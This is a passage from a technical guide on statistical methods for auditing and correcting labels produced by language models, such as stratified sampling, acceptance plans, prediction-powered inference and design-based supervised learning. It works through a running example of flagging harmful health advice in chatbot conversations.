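Multiplying each group's size by its standard deviation gives 8,000 × 0.49, or about 3,900, for the flagged group and 92,000 × 0.0995, or about 9,150, for the unflagged group. The team should therefore split its 1,000 audits in that proportion, auditing about 300 flagged and 700 unflagged conversations, which brings the standard error down to 0.41 points. A simple random sample using human labels alone would need about 3,150 audits to reach the same standard error.

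| 1,000 audits | Standard error of prevalence (points) | Standard error of recall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, human labels only | 0.73 | 4.9 |
| 80 flagged, 920 unflagged | 0.53 | 4.6 |
| 500 flagged, 500 unflagged | 0.45 | 6.0 |
| 300 flagged, 700 unflagged | 0.41 | 5.1 |

Part of the gain comes from using the known sizes of the two groups, as the second row shows. The 300–700 split is also best for estimating the overall error rate, because the model's errors vary within each group exactly as much as harmful advice does. It is not the best for recall, which depends mostly on the misses. A sample of 500 unflagged conversations contains only about five misses, compared with nine in the simple random sample. The best split therefore depends on which figure the team needs.

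### When groups help and when they don't

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation of every group, which the team can't know before the audit. The team can estimate it from a small pilot audit in each group or from the model's own scores. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) takes the second approach, using s(1 − s), where s is the score, and requires at least two human labels per group. This works when the scores reflect how much human judgements vary. If the model is confident and wrong, its scores make a group look uniform when it isn't, and the group gets too few audits.

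Auditing equal numbers from each group can give a less accurate estimate than a simple random sample. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to a benchmark by stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers, using the stored correct answers in place of human labels. With equal numbers from each group, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 points. A simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, by the formula above. Equal allocation did worse because the model had given nearly all its answers similar confidence, so many of the audits went to tiny groups. Making the numbers proportional to group size reduced the error to 2.46 points, and perfect Neyman allocation reduced it only slightly more, to 2.41.

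Allocating human ratings by group often saves only a modest amount of work. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human ratings a team needs alongside ratings from a model. The largest saving from allocating by group is 12.9% of the human work, which occurs when the model explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group and 10% in the other.

### Weighting by audit probability

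Once items have different chances of selection, the team has to weight the results. The standard method, inverse-probability weighting, divides each audited item's value by its audit probability, π:

estimated total = Σ y / π

Here y is 1 if the audited item contains harmful advice and 0 if it doesn't. With 500 audits in each group, a flagged conversation has a 1 in 16 chance of selection and an unflagged one has a 1 in 184 chance. The auditors should find about 300 harmful conversations among the flagged ones, each with a weight of 16, and about five among the unflagged ones, each with a weight of 184. That gives 4,800 + 920 = 5,720, the true total. Weighting also matters for recall. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) drew 500 stratified samples from a known population and found that weighted estimates of recall and similar measures generally reflected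 performance in the population better than unweighted ones.

The method requires every item to have an audit probability above zero. If the team audited only flagged conversations, the weighted total would be 4,800 and recall would appear to be 100%. Weighting cannot correct this, because the 920 misses could never enter the sample. Very small probabilities can make the estimate jump, because an error found in an item with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection counts as 10,000 errors.

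Concentrating an audit too heavily on suspect labels is therefore a mistake. If the team in the running example divided its 1,000 audits in proportion to the number of errors it expected in each group, it would audit 777 flagged conversations and 223 unflagged ones. The standard error of the overall error rate would be 0.63 points, no better than a simple random sample. The auditors would find over 300 errors to correct, compared with about 41 in a simple random sample, so the design is good for cleaning the dataset even though it is poor for estimating the error rate.

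Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, built a safeguard into ATLAS, a method for auditing labels on a fixed dataset. It gives part of the audit, ε, to all groups in proportion to their size and the rest by Neyman allocation:

chance of drawing from a group = ε × N / ΣN + (1 − ε) × N S / Σ(N S)

After each audit, ATLAS updates its predictions and recalculates these chances for the remaining items. The researchers tested it by replaying expert checks of 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. To estimate the error rate within two points, ATLAS needed a median of 603 audits, against 814 when it chose records at random. An earlier method that sampled in proportion to suspected error hadn't reached that precision after 5,000 audits. That method also calculates its intervals differently, so the sampling alone may not explain the gap. The advantage over random selection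 was much smaller on a dataset of names in news text, where ATLAS needed 281 audits and random selection needed 293.

ATLAS also lets auditors check the interval after every item and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. With ordinary intervals, a team that keeps checking and stops when the result looks good will claim more precision than it has.

### Why complaints can't measure an error rate

Auditing complaints can't show the error rate for the whole collection, because the probability that each conversation is audited is unknown. Suppose 100 users complain about conversations that the model labelled "not harmful", and auditors find that 70 of the labels are wrong. The error rate for the collection could still be 0.1% or 10%. Complaints come from people who notice a problem, and a woman who feels well after a chatbot told her she could stop taking her blood-pressure tablets has no reason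 to complain. The audit probabilities are also unknown when an experienced reviewer picks the sample by hand or when the sample comes from software that searches for label errors.

Items that draw complaints can reveal a flaw in the guideline. A team can also include them in a valid estimate of the error rate by putting them all in a separate group and auditing every one. Each item's audit probability is then 1, so each error counts once. The team still has to audit a random sample of all other items.

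Auditors also have to choose the right unit to sample at random. The formulas assume that errors occur independently, but ten messages from one conversation may all be wrong for the same reason. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* advises sampling whole sentences instead of individual names within them, and whole images instead of individual marked objects. For chatbots, the safest unit is usually the whole conversation.

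### Rare categories

For something rare, a margin in percentage points says little. An estimate of 1% with a margin of one point could mean almost anything from none to twice as many. It is more useful to ask for a margin of r relative to the true rate:

n ≈ (1.96 / r)² × (1 − p) / p

To estimate the 1% rate of missed harm to within a fifth of its value, the team would have to audit about 9,500 unflagged conversations. At a rate of 0.1%, it would need about 96,000, more than the whole group contains. In both cases, the auditors would have to find nearly 100 misses, and they would spend almost all their time reading conversations that contain none.

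Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, study this problem because EU law requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation. They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million online comments. It classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. To measure that recall, someone has to find the toxic comments among those the filter let through, 4.1% of which were toxic.

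Wei and colleagues trained a second classifier to score the remaining comments, then grouped them by score. In simulated audits that used existing labels, the best designs needed as few as half the audits that random sampling did to estimate the 4.1% to within a fifth, while the worst needed just as many. They recommend groups of equal size and a pilot audit in each. They add one imaginary toxic comment and one imaginary harmless one to every pilot result, so a group with no toxic comments in its pilot still gets some audits. Using too many groups wastes labels because each needs a pilot. A poor classifier makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias it.

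The same approach would help in the running example. Suppose the model's scores identify a suspect group of 9,200 unflagged conversations that contains 736 of the 920 misses. The team could audit 105 flagged conversations, 349 from the suspect group and 546 from the other unflagged conversations. It would find about 29 misses instead of 9, and the standard error of recall would fall from 4.9 percentage points to 3.3. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain in a simulation with ten score groups and 60 audits in each. The spread of the recall estimates fell from 0.034 to 0.014, and that of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036.

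The model's scores should be used only to choose which labels to audit. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that classifiers for rare categories are often badly calibrated, so a team that treats the scores as true probabilities could choose a poor sample.

### Subgroups and unequal costs

A subgroup needs about as many audits as a whole collection for an equally precise estimate of its error rate. In the earlier example, 2,000 conversations were about prescribed drugs, and the model was wrong on about 40% of them. Estimating that rate within five points takes about 310 audits, even after the correction for sampling a large part of a small group. Ten such subgroups would take about 3,100. If the team can't do that many, a minimum of 60 audits per subgroup is a rough safeguard. If none of the 60 labels is wrong, the subgroup's error rate is probably below 5%.

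Some errors also do more harm than others. Suppose a missed case of harmful advice does ten times as much damage as a false flag, and the team wants to estimate the total damage. It multiplies each group's standard deviation by the damage done by the type of error that occurs in that group. The best split of 1,000 audits is then about 40 flagged and 960 unflagged. Auditing only 40 flagged conversations would give a very rough estimate of precision, so the team might still set a minimum of 100 or 200. Wei and colleagues would report precision and recall separately. In moderation, a false flag restricts someone's freedom of expression and a miss leaves discriminatory content online, and a single combined figure would hide how a platform balances the two.

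Some kinds of error affect a result more than others. The Kenyan records came from a scheme that pays landowners for improvements in wildlife, and labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species to the total. The diversity score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the experts' corrections. Lin, Krever and colleagues therefore choose records by how much a correction could change the score. In five tests with complex scores like this one, their method needed 36% to 71% fewer audits than random selection. A version that relies on a statistical model of the errors estimated the Kenyan score with 250 audits instead of 500. Its final interval contained the true score in 96 of 100 runs, but the intervals contained it at every check in only 71 runs. This version therefore lacks the guarantee that made early stopping safe. All these results also assume that the experts are always right.

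### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Sometimes a team doesn't need to know the error rate, only whether a batch of labels is good enough to use. Acceptance sampling, which the US military first used to check equipment on delivery, answers this more limited question. The team audits n labels and accepts the batch if it finds no more than c errors. If the batch is much larger than the sample and has an error rate of p, the chance of acceptance is:

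P(accept) = Σ [n! / (d! (n − d)!)] × pᵈ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, for d = 0 to c

The formula appears in NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards agency. For a plan to audit 200 labels and accept at five errors or fewer, it gives these results:

| True error rate of the batch | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 2% | 79% |
| 3% | 44% |
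| 4% | 19% |
| 5% | 6% |

If the team considers a 2% error rate acceptable and 5% unacceptable, the plan wrongly rejects a fifth of the good batches (the producer's risk) and wrongly accepts 6% of the bad ones (the consumer's risk). A team would normally set both risks first, then search for the smallest n, and the matching c, that meet them. The running example's labels, with an error rate of 4.12%, would pass about one time in six.

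Accepting a batch doesn't show that its error rate is below 2%. Five errors in 200 is a rate of 2.5%, with an exact upper bound of 5.2%. The share of accepted batches that are bad depends on the mix of incoming batches, so it can't be calculated from the plan alone, although a passage in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* suggests that the consumer's risk gives a probability of this kind. If nine in ten incoming batches have a 2% error rate and the rest have 5%, under 1% of accepted batches are bad, but this rises to 42% if the proportions are reversed.

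Acceptance sampling can take fewer audits than estimation because it can stop early. In double sampling, the team audits a small first sample and takes a second only if the result is unclear. In sequential sampling, the team checks after each item whether there is enough evidence to decide. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* simulated sequential sampling on two datasets with known errors, treating an error rate of 1% as acceptable and 3% as unacceptable. For the dataset with a 6.4% error rate, it needed 92 audits on average, while estimating the rate within one percentage point needed at least 803. For the other, with a 2% error rate, it needed 462 on average, against at least 992 for estimation. Batches with error rates between the two limits need more audits because the evidence stays ambiguous. The paper reports that acceptance sampling generally saves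 up to half the audits, but it gives the team only a rough idea of the error rate along with the decision to accept or reject the batch.

The calculation should also include the checks that follow a rejection. If people check every label in a rejected batch, NIST's formula for the average number of checks per batch is n + (1 − P(accept)) × (N − n). For batches of 10,000 with a 3% error rate, the plan above would require about 5,660 checks per batch, not 200. The average error rate after checking would be about 1.3% if the people made no mistakes.

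### Setting the size of an audit

The following procedure puts these steps in order, with numbers for a team that wants to estimate the prevalence of harmful advice in the running example to within one percentage point.

1. Decide which figure the audit has to supply and choose the unit to sample. Here the figure is prevalence and the unit is a whole conversation. If the team only has to accept or reject a batch, it should set two error rates and two risks and use an acceptance plan.
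2. Set the margin of error, or a relative margin if the category is rare.
3. Divide the collection into a few groups of known size, using the model's labels or scores. Put any complaints or other hand-picked items in a group that people will check completely.
4. Audit a random pilot of about 50 items in each group. Suppose 20 of the 50 flagged conversations turn out to be harmless and none of the 50 unflagged ones is harmful. After adding one imaginary case of each kind to both groups, the standard deviations are 0.49 and 0.14.
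5. Calculate the total as n = (1.96 × Σ(W × S) / m)² and divide it by Neyman allocation. This gives about 1,050 audits, 250 flagged and 800 unflagged. The pilot counts towards them. With perfect knowledge of the groups, about 660 would have been enough, while a simple random sample using human labels alone would need about 2,070.
6. Raise the numbers where a subgroup needs its own estimate or an important error would otherwise be too rare in the sample. A separate estimate for the drug conversations would take about 310 audits. Make sure that every item still has a reasonable chance of selection.
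7. Fix the stopping rule, draw the items at random within each group and record every audit probability before anyone sees the results.
8. Weight the results and use exact bounds for any group with few errors. Publish the number of audits and errors in each group together with the estimate and its interval.

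## How can a small audit correct figures computed from model labels?

The model in the running example flags 8% of conversations when only 5.72% contain harmful advice, although 96% of its labels are right. Its 3,200 false flags outnumber its 920 misses, so the errors don't cancel out. Labelling ten times as many conversations wouldn't help, because it would give 8% again with a smaller margin of error.

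### Accurate labels and false comparisons

Labelling errors can also distort comparisons. Suppose the 100,000 conversations come from two versions of the chatbot, 50,000 from each, and both versions give harmful advice 5.72% of the time. The older version writes long answers full of medical terms, which the model often mistakes for harmful advice. The model correctly flags 2,400 harmful conversations from each version, but it also wrongly flags 2,400 from the older version and only 800 from the newer one. In total, it flags 9.6% of the older version's conversations and 6.4% of the newer version's. At least 94% of the labels are right for each version, yet the older one appears to give harmful advice 1.5 times as often. The gap is almost 19 times its standard error, so it would easily pass any significance test.

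The same thing can happen in a regression, which estimates how an outcome changes with other variables. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that ignoring labelling errors can bias the result even when accuracy is above 90%. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) gives the example of an LLM that searches patient records for adverse events. Its errors will distort the estimated effects unless the error rate is the same for treated and untreated patients and for short and long hospital stays. Models also make different errors, so the finding depends on which model the researcher used.

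Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this kind when models coded interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their children. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 transcripts. When ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 did the same coding, their mistakes varied with the interviewee's characteristics, and some estimated effects differed greatly from those based on the experts' codes. These are old models, and they read machine translations of unusually subtle material.

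### LLM hacking

Researchers who repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social-science studies use the term "LLM hacking" for wrong conclusions that result from the choice of model or prompt. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with model labels, and counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference that the human labels didn't, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

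GPT-4o had the lowest overall risk. When the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a significant difference, its labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed its direction 4% of the time. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for these two kinds of hypothesis, which is 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. It is not a share of all hypotheses, although the researchers sometimes describe it that way.

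Accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong answer but did not remove it. In one task, some labels scored 93% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and still led to a 50% risk of a wrong answer. It was also easy to get a wrong answer on purpose by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

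The human labels are an imperfect standard here, because a difference counts as a wrong conclusion even if it just misses significance with human labels and just reaches it with model labels. Errors were most likely in such borderline cases, but they were also common far from the significance threshold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

### Adding the average difference

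The simplest correction uses a random audit to measure how far the model's average is from the human one. Count a "harmful" label as 1 and a "not harmful" label as 0. Then:

corrected rate = model's rate + average of (human label − model label) in the audit

In a random audit of 1,000 conversations, the team should find about 32 false flags, each with a difference of −1, and about 9 misses, each with a difference of +1. All the other differences are 0. The expected average difference is −2.28 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 8% − 2.28%, or 5.72%. This method, called a difference estimator, is right on average however bad the model is, because the average difference in a random audit is an unbiased estimate of the model's bias across the whole collection.

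The standard error depends on how much the differences vary:

standard error = √((error rate − bias²) / n) = √((0.0412 − 0.0228²) / 1,000) = 0.0064

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.64 percentage points. The same 1,000 human labels without the model have a standard error of 0.73 points, and it would take about 1,330 human labels alone to match the corrected estimate.

The gain is modest because harmful advice is rare. The model correctly labels 91,080 conversations as harmless, but these were never the main source of uncertainty. The audit now has to estimate the net effect of errors that occur in 4.12% of conversations, which is nearly as hard as directly estimating the 5.72% rate of harmful advice.

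The correction can even make the estimate worse. With H for the human label and M for the model label, the variance of the difference is:

Var(H − M) = Var(H) + Var(M) − 2 Cov(H, M)

This is smaller than Var(H), the variance of the human labels, only if the covariance is more than half of Var(M). For yes-or-no labels, precision must exceed the share of unflagged items that are harmful by more than 50 percentage points. In the running example the gap is 59 points (60% minus 1%), so the model narrowly meets this condition. If it made 5,000 false flags instead of 3,200, precision would fall to 49% and the standard error would rise to 0.76 points, which is higher than it would be using the human labels alone.

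### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

An older approach borrows from medical testing. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of items outside the category that the model correctly leaves unflagged. If p is the true prevalence, the reported rate is made up of true cases that the model catches and harmless items that it flags by mistake:

reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

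Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, sensitivity is 4,800 / 5,720, or 0.839, and specificity is 91,080 / 94,280, or 0.966. The corrected figure is (0.08 + 0.966 − 1) / (0.839 + 0.966 − 1), which gives 0.0572 when calculated with the unrounded sensitivity and specificity.

The first formula also implies that if the model has the same sensitivity and specificity for two groups, their reported rates differ by the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.805. A true gap of two points would be reported as 1.6 points. Equal error rates therefore shrink a true difference between groups but don't create one.

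This correction is most useful when the audit comes from an earlier month or another collection. Suppose harmful advice falls to 2% of conversations while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model would then flag 5.0% of conversations, and the formula would correctly return 2%. A team that relied on the earlier precision of 60% would get about 4%, because precision falls when true cases become rarer. But sensitivity and specificity can change too. If the remaining harmful advice is subtler, the model will catch less of it, and a correction based on the old sensitivity will be wrong.

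The formula also fails if sensitivity and specificity sum to 1. The model then flags harmful and harmless conversations equally often, so its flags contain no information, and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, small errors in either figure cause large errors in the result. For a rare category, specificity matters most. If the team estimated specificity at 95.6% instead of 96.6%, the corrected prevalence would fall from 5.7% to 4.5%. The result can also be negative, as it would be here if the model flagged only 3% of a new collection.

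This correction is a poor choice when the audit is a random sample of the collection. Estimating sensitivity and specificity from the same 1,000 audited items gives a standard error of 0.77 points, larger than that from the human labels alone.

### Prediction-powered inference

The difference estimator is the simplest case of prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The team needs model labels for the whole collection and human labels for a random sample of it. In a later version, the team can also choose how much weight to give the model. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) describes the estimate as the human average plus a weighted correction:

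estimate = human average in audit + λ × (model average in collection − model average in audit)

If λ is 0, the team ignores the model, and if λ is 1, it gets the difference estimator. Suppose 9% of the audited conversations happen to be flagged, when the figure for the collection is 8%. The audit probably contains too many harmful conversations as well, so the estimate should come down. The best λ determines by how much:

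λ = Cov(H, M) / Var(M)

Here λ is 0.59, and the standard error falls to 0.53 points. Weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their known sizes gives the same result, so a team that only wants a prevalence figure doesn't need special software.

When λ is set to its best value and the collection is much larger than the audit, the corrected estimate has 1 − ρ² times the variance of the human-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. In the running example ρ is 0.69, so the corrected estimate from 1,000 audited items is as precise as a human-only estimate from about 1,910. Matching the precision of 10,000 human labels with the same audit would require a correlation of about 0.95.

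PPI also works for regressions. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) describes it as first fitting the regression to the model labels, then using the audited items to estimate and remove the distortion. In a linear regression, the team can regress the audit differences on the same variables and add the resulting coefficients to the original ones. The model labels show a gap of 3.2 points between the two chatbot versions, and the expected gap in the audit differences is −3.2 points, so the expected corrected gap is zero.

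The method assumes that the audited items are a random sample from the same population as the rest and that the human labels are right. The model must also label both sets in the same way. If the team has adjusted the model's prompt to fit the audited items, the model will be more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

### Design-based supervised learning

Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami and colleagues also introduced in 2023, uses the audit to learn how far to trust each kind of model label. The team trains a small statistical model, g, to predict the human label from the LLM's label and anything else it knows about the item, such as the chatbot version. It then calculates a corrected value for every item:

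corrected value = g + (r / π) × (y − g)

Here r is 1 if people audited the item and 0 if they didn't, π is the audit probability and y is the human label. In the running example, g would be about 0.60 for flagged conversations and 0.01 for unflagged ones. An unflagged conversation that nobody audits gets a value of 0.01. If the audit probability is 1 in 100, an audited one gets 0.01 + 100 × 0.99, or 99.01, if auditors find the advice harmful, and −0.99 if they find it harmless. Individual values can be below 0 or far above 1, but they average out to the true rate. The team then runs its regression on the corrected values instead of the labels.

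The team splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a version of g trained on the others, so that an item's human label doesn't influence its own prediction. The team must also know every item's audit probability, which can't be zero but can differ between items, unlike in the basic form of PPI. Chew and Williams (2026) explain in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* that a poor g makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Standard DSL treats every audit label as correct, so they also extend the method to audits in which experts settle only some of the human labels.

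Both methods have free software. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists the Python package ppi_py for PPI and the R package dsl for DSL. The dsl package can also correct a regression in which the labels are an explanatory variable, not the outcome.

### Confidence-driven inference

The methods so far correct for errors after a team has chosen its sample. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, use the LLM's confidence to choose the sample as well. The LLM labels each text and then states the probability that its answer is right. People label some texts, and the team trains a predictor of the LLM's squared error from its stated confidence, updating it after every 50 or 100 texts or so. Each text's audit probability is proportional to the square root of its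 predicted squared error, scaled to fit the budget. For an average, the final estimate is:

estimate = average of [λM + (H − λM) × r / π]

The average covers the whole collection. For an unaudited item, r is 0, so only λM remains. As in PPI, the team chooses λ to minimize the expected error.

If the predictor learned the true error rates of the two groups in the running example, it would send about 355 flagged and 645 unflagged conversations to auditors. With a λ of 0.6, the standard error would be 0.42 points, almost the same as with the best stratified sample. The table compares this with the other methods.

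| Method, with 1,000 audits | Standard error (points) | Human labels alone needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity, from the same audit | 0.77 | 910 |
| Human labels only | 0.73 | 1,000 |
| Difference estimator | 0.64 | 1,330 |
| PPI with the best λ, or DSL | 0.53 | 1,910 |
| Confidence-driven inference | 0.42 | 3,090 |

The last two rows are best cases, because the team would have to estimate λ, g and the error rates from its own audits.

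Gligorić and colleagues tested their method on existing human labels for politeness, stance on global warming and media bias. One task was to estimate how hedging affects the perceived politeness of 5,480 online requests. They report that the method reduced the human labels needed by over 25% in each setting. The method requires the model's stated confidence to help predict the model's errors, but not to be accurate.

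They also say that the method can't do worse than human labels alone, but their argument is only that, for a given sampling rule, the best λ does at least as well as a λ of 0. If the confidence scores are misleading, the sampling rule may be worse than choosing texts at random with equal chances, and adjusting λ can't make up for that. The confidence interval is still valid in large samples, as long as every text has some chance of being selected.

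### Keeping the probabilities

A hard label records only the most probable category, so a model may label two conversations "not harmful" after giving one a 2% probability of harm and the other 45%. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether keeping the probabilities improves a correction. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category in three datasets covering opinion in news sentences, hate speech and protest events. They compared these probabilities with hard labels taken from the same answers, across 2,000 repeated samples of stored human labels.

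Probabilities gave more accurate regression coefficients than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset when human labels were used to correct them, but in only five without correction. With correction, using probabilities reduced the typical error by 3–21% for the difference estimator and by 0.6–4% for DSL, which already used the audit to estimate how reliable each label was. When the audit was small, DSL with probabilities needed about 6–12% fewer human labels to match DSL with hard labels on the news and protest data. The reduction on hate speech was smaller and, for one model, about zero.

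In the running example, suppose the model gives a high probability of harm to half of its 8,000 flags, and 90% of these are right, compared with 30% of the rest. DSL can then use 0.9 and 0.3 as its predictions instead of 0.6 for every flag, which reduces the standard error from 0.53 to 0.46 points. The probabilities have to separate likely errors from unlikely ones, but they don't have to be accurate, because the human labels correct them. The probabilities take almost no space to store, and a team can't recover them from hard labels later.

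### A correct rate with incorrect labels

None of these corrections fixes the labels of unaudited conversations. DSL's corrected values can't replace those labels either, because a value of 99.01 or −0.99 has no meaning for a single conversation.

Chew and Williams point out that researchers often want to know how something varies between groups, not whether each record has the right label. A team that needs accurate individual labels, for example to train another model, has to send more items to people or improve the labelling model.

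A correction for the whole collection may not work for its parts either. Subtracting 2.28 points from both chatbot versions would give 7.3% for the older one and 4.1% for the newer one, when both should be 5.72%. To compare them, the team has to audit enough conversations from each version to estimate its correction separately.

### Is the correction worth the trouble?

All the methods that audit the collection itself depend on human labels that would give an unbiased estimate on their own. In the study of LLM hacking, these labels were often enough. Using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the average risk of a wrong conclusion to about 20%, lower than any method that used an LLM. When uncorrected model labels were added for the remaining items, the analysis showed false differences in 30–38% of the cases where there were none. Confidence-driven inference kept this rate near 5% with as few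 as 100 human labels, but the correction methods missed many real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than adding uncorrected labels did.

For example, with 500 audits of each chatbot version, the corrected gap has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The correction removes the false gap of 3.2 points, but the team would also miss a real gap of two points about two times in three. Using human labels alone would give a slightly wider margin of 2.9 points. Any valid correction has this problem, because it must include the uncertainty that the uncorrected analysis leaves out.

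The LLM-hacking comparison may be somewhat unfair to the corrections because it includes tasks in which the human sample covered up to 70% of the dataset, leaving few other items for the model to add information about. But Wang and Li also found that, on hate speech and protests, the difference estimator with hard labels was less accurate than human labels alone for all three models. This estimator gives the model's labels full weight, which makes it the version of PPI that can reduce accuracy.

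Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues report more favourable results. They compared PPI and DSL with expert labels alone on four datasets, using labels from four models and 250 repetitions. On average, PPI was more accurate than expert labels alone at every sample size, and DSL was usually better still. On a misinformation dataset, however, DSL was worse than both at every size, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They started at 200 expert labels because the corrections became unstable with fewer.

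Wang and Li also found that DSL, even with hard labels, had a typical error 7–18% lower than that of human labels alone. A team would need roughly 15–50% more human labels to get the same improvement. Some of this gain may not be due to the LLM, because DSL also learned from the other variables, while the human-only method used a fixed guess for every item.

The same results show why typical error alone isn't enough to judge a method. On the protest data, the uncorrected model labels gave more accurate coefficients than any corrected version, because their bias happened to be smaller than the sampling error that a correction adds. On the news data, uncorrected labels from Qwen3-32B, used as probabilities, did worse than human labels alone. A team with only a small audit can't reliably tell which of these cases applies to its own data, and uncorrected labels don't give it a valid margin of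 error.

The gain is therefore usually modest, as the objection says, but a saving of a quarter matters when experts do the labelling. With a few hundred randomly chosen human labels, a team should generally use DSL or PPI with a tuned weight, and report the human-only estimate next to the corrected one. If the corrected interval is hardly narrower than the human-only one, the model's labels have added little, and any remaining budget should go on more human labels.

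## How often should audits be repeated, and what should follow a bad one?

An audit measures the labels from one period, and the error rate can drift afterwards if the pipeline keeps running. Suppose the model in the running example now labels 100,000 new conversations every week, with an error rate of about 4%. That rate could rise if users start asking about a new drug that the model handles badly, if the model or its prompt changes, or if the team revises the guideline so that some labels that used to be right are now wrong. The measured rate can also change even if the model labels exactly as before, because new auditors join or the existing ones gradually become stricter.

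### Measured cases of drift

Most of the recent evidence concerns models. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of model versions on essay marking. Every version change made the marks measurably stricter or more lenient, and four also clearly changed agreement with human markers. For example, agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by more when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5.

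A model can also change without a new name. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports on 18 months of giving GPT models the same task, predicting an electrical property of materials. The typical error varied by 9% for GPT-4 and 19% for GPT-3.5, and there was a jump within a day when OpenAI changed its service in November 2024. These were numerical predictions, not labels, but a labelling pipeline that relies on a hosted model is exposed to the same kind of change.

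After an update, a model can make different errors even if its overall error rate stays the same. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) tested Gemini on twelve classification tasks before and after an update from 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. It got seven right both times, but not the same seven. Twelve tasks are too few to show how common this is. Such a change would matter to a team that had set its routing threshold or subgroup corrections using the old pattern of errors.

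Changes to prompts have similar effects. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026), two models often gave different labels when the researchers reworded a prompt without changing its meaning. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 chatbot answers on five scales, then repeated the scoring with a prompt that reserved the top mark for flawless work. On a range from 0 to 1, average scores fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five scales. Switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash instead raised the averages on four scales by 0.02 to 0.07. Although the averages moved little, the two models gave identical scores to only 63% to 83% of the answers, depending on the scale.

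There is much less evidence on new kinds of data. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Netflix uses to pass or reject short texts explaining why it recommends a title. Weekly audits over five weeks found no drift, even on newly added titles. The literature searches described below found no measured case of auditors drifting.

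### Audits by calendar, by volume or by event

Netflix audits on a fixed weekly schedule. Each week it samples about 300 explanations, split in fixed proportions among those shown unchanged, those shown after revision and those rejected. It oversamples newer titles, and at least three people label each explanation. A fixed schedule makes the workload predictable and can catch unannounced changes, but it does not account for how many labels the model produces between audits, so if traffic doubles, twice as many labels are at risk.

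Auditing by volume keeps the number of checks in proportion to traffic. A team that audits one in every 500 conversations would check 200 a week if it handled 100,000, and 400 if traffic doubled. A subject or customer with few conversations could go unaudited for months, so the team might also set a maximum time between audits for each.

Other teams audit after particular events. In the system described in *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025), experts label recent outputs at each major version update. The developers compare these labels with the judge model's and retrain the model if its performance has dropped substantially.

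A change of model or prompt should always trigger an audit, because it can affect every later label at once. It is also a cheap moment to audit, because the team can run both versions on the same conversations before switching. Suppose they disagree on 5,000 out of 100,000. With yes-or-no labels, exactly one version is right each time they disagree, and the other 95,000 conversations can't affect the comparison. If auditors check 200 of the 5,000 at random and the new version is right on 120, the error rate will fall by about one percentage point:

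change in error rate = 5% × (40% − 60%) = −1 point

The standard error is 0.35 points. The team would need more than 5,000 conversations for each version to compare them this precisely with separate audits.

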